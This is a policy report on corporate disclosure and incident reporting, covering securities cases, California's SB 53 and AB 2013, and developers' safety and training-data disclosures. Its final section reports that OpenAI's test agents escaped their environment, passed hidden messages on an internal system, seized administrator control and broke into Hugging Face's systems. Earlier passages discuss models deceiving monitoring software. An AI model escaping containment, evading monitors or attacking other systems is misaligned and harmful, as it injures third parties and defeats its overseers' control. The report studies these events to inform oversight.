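Prosecutors did charge Sullivan, and in October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, meaning that he had concealed the hackers' serious crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. He warned that the next such defendant would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis", according to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026).

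On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that the jury might have convicted him for staying silent when he personally had no duty to disclose anything to the FTC. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime. Everyone accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break such a duty can be as guilty as if the duty were his own. The court upheld both convictions in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (US Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

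The duty to report helped prosecutors hold an individual responsible for hiding the breach, though it did not uncover the breach itself. The threat of personal prosecution works on an executive who expects to have left before the company pays. However, the obstruction charge depended on an investigation that happened to be open, and the misprision charge depended on a crime by outsiders. If an AI developer conceals that its own model has evaded its controls, there may be no open investigation and no crime by outsiders.

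### A gang's complaint and the SolarWinds case

In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a Californian company that sells lending software to banks. The gang then complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had missed the four-day disclosure deadline in the new cyber-incident rule, and posted a copy of the complaint online. The rule did not bind MeridianLink until the next month, and even then the deadline would not have started with the attack. MeridianLink confirmed an incident but said it had found no evidence that anyone had entered its main platforms.

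The rule still let the gang threaten to report its victims, which gave it a reason to expose breaches. A gang is a poor substitute for an honest reporter because a victim may buy its silence, as Uber did, and the rule can then simply raise the ransom. But the gang's complaint does make it riskier for a company to refuse to pay and also keep the breach secret.

Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texan company, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud over statements about security made before and after the attack. It alleged that they had exaggerated how secure the company was and played down risks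 that its engineers were describing to one another in private.

In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. He found that the general warnings of a possible attack in SolarWinds' required filings were adequate. He also threw out the claims over the Form 8-K announcing the attack and the argument that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls. The main claim to survive concerned a statement on the company's website that described specific practices, such as strong passwords, and that no disclosure rule had required.

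In October 2024 the SEC reached settlements with four companies affected by the same attack, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, fining them a total of about $7 million for misleading descriptions of what the hackers had done to them. But in November 2025 it dropped the rest of its case against SolarWinds and Brown, and it cannot bring the same claims again.

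## What compliance costs, and who falls outside the rules

Servier, GSK, Roche and Uber all failed to make required reports. Many other firms don't have to report, usually because lawmakers wanted to spare small companies a cost that matters little to large ones. Economists can study the effects of the rules by comparing companies just above and just below a size cut-off, which are much alike except that only the larger ones have to comply.

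### What an audit rule cost small companies

The most studied cut-off comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and the outside auditor to give its own opinion of them. The SEC repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) under $75 million, and Congress later permanently exempted these companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion.

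In *The effect of SOX section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. Audit fees roughly doubled for those that had to comply. Their managers also reported profits more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies, apparently because shareholders thought the better accounts were worth less than they cost.

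The cost has since fallen. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 96 companies in 2025 and found that median audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, then levelled off. The sample was not representative. These companies were also already doing the managers' part of the work, so this figure and the earlier one do not measure quite the same thing.

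A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes Oxley takes toll on smaller firms*. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that audits were already disproportionately expensive for small firms before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and became more so afterwards. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, found the evidence on the act's net benefit to society inconclusive.

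### Staying small on purpose

An exemption also gives a company a reason not to grow. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies kept themselves under $75 million. In the published version, their methods included investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and announcing more bad news. It is an odd result for a disclosure law that companies published bad news to lower their share price and so avoid an audit.

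*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies near the compliance threshold lost market value in the quarters the SEC's rule uses to measure it, while similar companies gained. Some appear to have understated their earnings to lower their value. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to do this, and an outside check on the accounts would be most useful at those companies.

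In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu estimated the cost of regulation from the number of companies that bunch just below several regulatory thresholds. If a company that would naturally have a float of $77 million keeps it at $74.9 million, avoiding the rules must be worth about as much to it as the growth it gave up. They put the cost of disclosure and governance rules at about 4% of market value for the median American listed company, and found that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

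The 4% estimate depends on how much it costs a company to stay small. If insiders can cut the float cheaply by buying shares from outsiders, many companies would stay just below the threshold even if the rule cost them little.

### Companies that left the market

Some companies went further and left their market rather than file reports with the SEC. Before 1999, a company could have its shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for shares not listed on an exchange, without filing anything with the SEC. A new rule then required companies to file if they wanted to stay. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz, in *Economic consequences of SEC disclosure regulation* (2005), found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a market where their shares kept trading without SEC reports.

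The change raised the share prices of companies that had filed all along and made their shares permanently easier to trade, possibly because investors had less reason to worry about the other companies on the list. Shares in companies that started to file also became easier to trade.

Bushee and Leuz found that the companies that left were mainly small, and the cost of filing is enough to explain why a very small company would leave. But later work suggests that some companies that stopped filing may have been the ones investors most needed to know about. Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang (2008) studied companies that stopped filing but kept trading, which investors call "going dark". Many were in distress or couldn't afford the cost of filing after Sarbanes-Oxley. At others, controlling insiders seem to have wanted less scrutiny, particularly where governance was weak. Share prices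 fell by around 10% when companies went dark, which suggests that investors suspected insiders of avoiding scrutiny.

Exempting a company that stays in the market also has a cost. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that small companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 because they did not need an auditor's opinion of their controls. By their estimate, exempt companies that left faulty controls unrepaired over the same period lost $719 million in future earnings. Nearly all the exempt companies saved on fees, and a minority of them had the losses.

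The companies that left the Bulletin Board carried a small share of the market's total dollar risk, though they were probably much riskier per dollar invested than those that stayed. A regulator who cares about total harm can tolerate their exit as long as harm grows with company size. That is roughly true of shareholder losses, but a small AI developer could release a model that does enormous harm.

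### Reports that nobody needs

Firms that remain subject to a disclosure rule may report too much. Trivial events cost almost nothing to report, so they are the easiest to collect, and few disclosure rules penalise pointless reports.

The FDA received more than two million adverse event reports a year in the early 2020s, most of them useful only in bulk. The best evidence on wasted effort comes from clinical trials, where companies must send the agency urgent reports of unexpected harms that a drug may have caused. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited 160 of these reports from cancer trials and found that only 22 (14%) were useful. The agency's cancer office was receiving more than 17,000 a year.

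European data protection authorities have the same difficulty. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%, or about 160,000 a year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported that half of the 7,781 breaches organisations notified in 2024 were letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Soon after the GDPR took effect in 2018, the British regulator said that, after discussion, about a third of the organisations calling its breach line did not need to report.

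Over-reporting does some good, because a regulator may see a pattern in small cases, and a firm that reports trivia has at least set up a way to notice problems. But officials have to spend time reading every report. California's AI rules have so far carried the opposite risk, of too few reports, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly.

### Most Claude models fall below California's line

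Both the original training run and reinforcement learning count toward SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Outside estimates cited by Carnegie Endowment (2025) put only a few models above the threshold when the law passed, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon.

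On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of the article, the user who started the thread noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models also fall below the threshold under California's way of counting.

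Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought some earlier Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, fell below that threshold. If he is right, the law covers Anthropic's most capable models but not the ones just behind them.

A large developer's duties differ a good deal between the two groups:

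| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Model below 10^26 from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Encouraged, not required |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Penalty of up to $1 million | Outside the ban |

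If an Opus model below the computing threshold deceived Anthropic's monitoring software during ordinary work, the company could lawfully withhold this from Cal OES, however serious the deception. An employee who reported it might still have legal protection, because the whistleblower chapter extends to smaller models. Earlier drafts of the bill also covered general-purpose models below the threshold, but amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025 removed them.

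The compute threshold matters less for the company as a whole, because one model above it brings a developer under the law and later models don't undo that. If Nesov's guess about Mythos and Fable is right, Anthropic must keep a framework and an anonymous reporting channel whatever it trains next. But a developer that never crosses the threshold has no obligations under SB 53, even with revenue of $50 billion. The law therefore gives an advantage to companies that learn to train powerful models with less compute.

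Cost would not stop Anthropic from crossing the computing threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip if the chip averages 40% of its top speed, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $140 million in less than two days. The $500 million revenue test and the computing test were meant to identify the same very large companies, but only the revenue test still does so reliably.

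Lawyers had worried more about the opposite problem. Orrick warned that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more and more developers over a fixed threshold. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They started from public estimates of training compute, so their forecast is probably too high if the estimates for other companies' models are as inflated as those for Claude. Both problems can occur together, because an inefficient company may use 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model while a better one trains a stronger model with half as many.

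In an early example, the committee's own analysis included DeepSeek's R1 in its list of modern frontier models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that R1's base model took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the amount needed for the bill to apply.

### Developers abroad

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download the weights of its models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training). Even if DeepSeek's revenue exceeded $500 million, SB 53's main duties would not apply to it, because a developer must first meet the computing threshold. Lowering that threshold might not help much, because California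 would have to collect its fine from a company with few or no assets in the United States and could not question the engineers.

A government can instead make disclosure a condition of doing business in its market. Securities regulators have done this with some success. For more than a decade China refused to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to ban trading in their shares. China agreed to allow inspections in 2022. The first inspections covered eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. But in August 2022, shortly before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

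The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. The EU puts similar pressure on developers that sell access to a model through an app or a programming interface, because they need customers. A foreign provider of a covered model must appoint a representative in the Union, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Open-source providers are exempt from appointing a representative unless their model poses systemic risk.

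Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because the developer may earn nothing in the countries where people use them. Regulators could put the duty on intermediaries instead. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services within weeks of its release in January 2025, and a state could forbid cloud companies to host a powerful model unless its developer had published test results. This would give some protection to banks and hospitals, which mostly use models through such services. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights and running them on rented or stolen machines. It also would not reveal an incident inside a laboratory in Hangzhou, which is the kind of information SB 53's incident reports are supposed to provide.

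A developer in the United States can also fall below the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. A company like that could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have to provide only a brief transparency report and incident reports, and it would face no penalty for withholding them.

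### What the rules might cost an AI developer

Most published estimates cover the EU's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and predate the final AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, estimated that a small business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000. Most of the gap comes from the cost of setting up a quality management system, which was put at €193,000 to €330,000 in the study behind the Commission's assessment. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, replied that many firms already have such a system.

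SB 53 requires only documents, not such a system, so these figures are a poor guide to its cost. If a large developer hired 20 people at $500,000 each to write its frameworks, run the required assessments and handle incidents, it would spend $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, a noticeable expense. For Anthropic, it would be about 0.025% of a computing bill of close to $40 billion a year. The $10 million would also be ten times the maximum fine for one violation, so a company that considered only the money might prefer to pay the fine.

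These costs support exempting small developers from some duties more than from others. A framework or a yearly audit costs a ten-person company nearly as much as it costs a very large one. The Assembly committee added the revenue test, then set at $100 million, in July 2025 to avoid burdening smaller startups. But incident reporting costs a company with no incidents almost nothing beyond the cost of detecting them, so there is little reason to exempt small developers from it.

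### Where else to draw the line

A computing threshold lets developers know in advance whether the law applies, because they can estimate how much computing power a training run will use. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limits because they are clear and exempt most companies, but concedes that a fixed number will become a less accurate measure of capability over time. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed the act would need only 10^26 by the end of January 2027, and efficiency has probably improved faster than that.

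From January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the threshold each year, but only the legislature can make them. LawAI, a legal research institute, had urged that the California policy report clearly call for updating scope definitions, because they can turn out too broad and too narrow at the same time. Kumar and Manning suggested a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady but would still miss an efficient model.

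Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as in Europe, would probably bring in most of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. Anthropic's draft federal bill used that figure. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is strong if every covered company must write a framework and hire auditors, but weak if most need only report incidents.

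Capability would be the most direct trigger, but somebody has to measure it. Kaplan's article discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on themselves. Pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will become, but it leaves out what the model learns in reinforcement learning, and only the developer can see it unless the law requires publication. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer could stay outside the law by not running them, unless an official or an outside evaluator ran them instead.

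Lawmakers could also regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed covering companies that spend more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development each year. The rule would apply to every Claude model, as well as to a laboratory with large investments and no revenue. A company could hardly avoid it by staying small, since keeping its research spending under $1 billion would leave it behind rivals spending many times more. The rule would miss frugal developers and those in China, for which company size is the wrong measure.

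## What AI developers have published under the new laws

A developer that meets every threshold can still leave the public uninformed by publishing nothing, something too vague to use, or something wrong. Outsiders can notice a missing document if they know where it should be and when it was due. Readers can see that a document is vague, although it may still satisfy the law. Wrong statements are the hardest to catch, because readers must know the facts from another source.

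### Training-data summaries in Europe

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) review the five training data summaries they had found seven months after the EU's duty to publish them took effect. Four passed, including one by the open-source company Hugging Face. Swiss AI, a public research initiative, earned top marks throughout for its model Apertus. Only Microsoft's summary, for its Phi model, failed.

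Four of the five summaries passed, but none covered a leading model. The 80% pass rate also leaves out OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had published no summary. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the official template requires.

Cost is a poor explanation, since small research teams produced summaries. But those teams also had less to lose by publishing them. The makers of Apertus, for example, had built it to be open, including its training data, so their summary revealed little new. The grades depend on a marking scheme that the reviewers designed with support from Mozilla, which campaigns for more openness. But anyone can check whether a summary exists.

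The review appeared before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission has had that power since August 2, 2026, and the missing companies may have published summaries since the review. Developers have until August 2027 to summarise the data behind models that were on the market before the duty began, but they must already do so for newer models.

### Training-data statements in California

California's AB 2013 lists 12 topics that a developer's statement on its training data must cover. The law sets no format, and each developer posts its statement on its own website, so even a missing statement is hard to notice. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert from mid-January, mentioned statements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, also found one from Google.

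| Developer | Form of the statement | Copyrighted material | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Short text that touches on all 12 topics | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" | May be present; the company takes steps to reduce it |
| Google | One brief text for all its generative AI services | May be present, used under licence or as the law allows | Present in some datasets |
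| Anthropic | Answers each topic in turn, with the most detail | Includes public content in which others may hold rights | Present "incidentally"; the company uses tools to obscure sensitive data |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training data in broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data (computer-generated material). Neither names any datasets. Anthropic says it gathers public pages with a web crawler, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects them. xAI has also posted a statement that lists broad categories, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026). These companies have all published something, but an illustrator still can't find out whether they trained on her drawings.

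Outsiders also can't tell whether the statements are true without the training data itself. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may never reproduce a text it trained on, and that it may stitch fragments together into a word-for-word copy of a passage its training data didn't contain. Testing the finished model therefore proves little.

Lawsuits are one way to test what developers say about their training data. In copyright litigation over its AI training, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. A federal judge told the company's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to the Law360 article *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The remark was not a finding, and Meta had not made the disclosure under AB 2013. But Meta's opponents had a financial reason to examine its answer, and AB 2013 doesn't assign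 anyone to check developers' disclosures.

### The price of a frank answer

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps in laws of this kind. One, the specification gap, is between a law's purpose and the facts it requires developers to disclose. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs to be able to look the book up in the training data, and no current law lets her do this. California's legislators widened this gap in response to industry objections by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give the number of data points as a range.

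An enforcement gap exists when the law imposes a duty but nobody checks compliance. Nutrition labels inspired many proposals for AI transparency, but Shen and colleagues treat them as a warning. In 1994 the FDA sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

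Because AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, the state Attorney General would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they couldn't collect the penalty.

A frank answer could cost a developer far more than the penalty for not complying. A developer that admits to using a pirated library gives authors evidence for a copyright suit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from such libraries. If a frank statement raised the chance of a similar settlement by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 6,000 violations. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply.

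The state might be able to claim 6,000 violations, because California courts have sometimes counted one for each person a business misled. But it is cheaper for a developer to touch on every topic, admit only what everyone already assumes, and publish what is arguably a "high-level summary" than to break the law. OpenAI's and Google's statements look much like this, although caution about trade secrets would produce the same wording.

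Even an exact and truthful summary might not change much, a problem known here as the impact gap. Customers can't punish a developer for training on most of the internet if its rivals have all done the same. Firms may also adapt in ways that nobody wanted. After US law began requiring sesame labels, some food makers added sesame to more products and declared it, because that was safer for them than risking an undeclared trace.

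Shen and colleagues wrote just as AB 2013 took effect, so they were predicting how it would be enforced. California's Justice Department had already asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI. The American Bazaar reported in March 2026 that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on December 29, 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to obey. In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted him as finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days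 later, according to Popular AI. Until it does, xAI must comply like everyone else.

The appeal concerns only the temporary block, but the court's reasoning could affect every other AI reporting law. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding. California wants the lenient test that courts use for factual statements about products, and Bonta called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

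According to LawAI, if xAI's broadest arguments succeeded, they would cast doubt on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and reporting duties outside AI. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to the other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to lean towards California, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

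The other developers' vague statements help both California and xAI in court. If a few paragraphs satisfy the law, xAI can hardly claim that compliance would reveal its methods to rivals. But the less the summaries contain, the harder it is for California to argue that they help consumers choose. The state's lawyers have told the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions. That position may help the law survive, but it could also make it awkward to demand more detail from OpenAI or Google later.

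### Safety frameworks and the complaint against OpenAI

Two independent scorecards from December 2025 provide a baseline for how open developers were about safety just before SB 53 took effect. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. xAI scored 14. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave no company a grade above C+ in its AI Safety Index.

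Neither scorecard measures compliance with SB 53. The first covers subjects outside the act, such as training data, and the second grades how companies behave as well as what they publish. Scorecards like these are good at finding missing and vague documents but much worse at finding false ones, because the scorers rely mostly on what the developers have written.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. At that level the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires a developer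 to follow its framework.

OpenAI denied the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that its framework required the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

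OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework's text meant and how autonomous the model was. Anyone can read the framework, so outsiders could spot the apparent breach within days, and a court could settle what the words mean. The model's autonomy is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led a global benchmark for autonomous tasks. That is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but only OpenAI had the full test results.

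The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The public would learn of a lawsuit, but might never know if the office looked into the complaint and dropped it.

The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to avoid such disputes can therefore promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company choose its own plan and be honest about following it.

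### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

The best-documented dispute over an inaccurate disclosure concerns how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The company publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the August 14, 2026 report, it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code entering its production systems. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

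The policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of improvement. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects its models' abilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that AI is the cause.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested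 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

It is debatable whether the public report was wrong or only incomplete. The statement that research was "not yet" twice as fast matched the company's best guess, and SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith. But no measurement of research speed is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the public version left out the company's doubt about whether the speed had doubled. The public could not have noticed the omission, because the report gave a number and looked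 like a candid admission.

METR could see the difference because Anthropic gave it unusual access. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment, and did not ask to try unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

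METR also made its own estimate. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark trend gave 1.9, other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and a trend that included other developers' models gave 1.4. These October estimates can't show that the August report was too low, because research may have sped up in between. The main evidence that Anthropic understated its progress is the company's own private figures.

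The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. In Ding's model of safety warnings, this drawback of disclosure is greatest for leading laboratories, so the explanation is credible, although a company with something to hide could give the same one. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

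Other reviews have had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public text.

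SB 53 did not require Anthropic to give METR access. A developer that refuses such visits can't be caught this way, so the best evidence of an understatement comes from one of the more open companies. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that, for eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is hard to see how anyone outside the company could have discovered this.

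The public can't read the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to California. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. The paper suggests benchmark scores, how long the models work without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. An auditor could check figures like these against the company's records much more easily than a phrase such as "significantly faster".

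Anthropic made its clearest public statement in a securities filing. In early November 2026, as Cotra noted, it warned in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Investors who lose money over a material error in an S-1 can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Such lawsuits are a much larger threat than SB 53's $1 million penalty, though METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic just as much.

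## How the 2026 Hugging Face break-in became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Nobody had directed these agents to attack another company. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it played no part in making the break-in public.

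### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the technical report it published on August 26. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal system that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but the public did not learn of them until August.

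On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

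The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face detected them without help and announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data, so it did not yet know whether it owed any customer a notice. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

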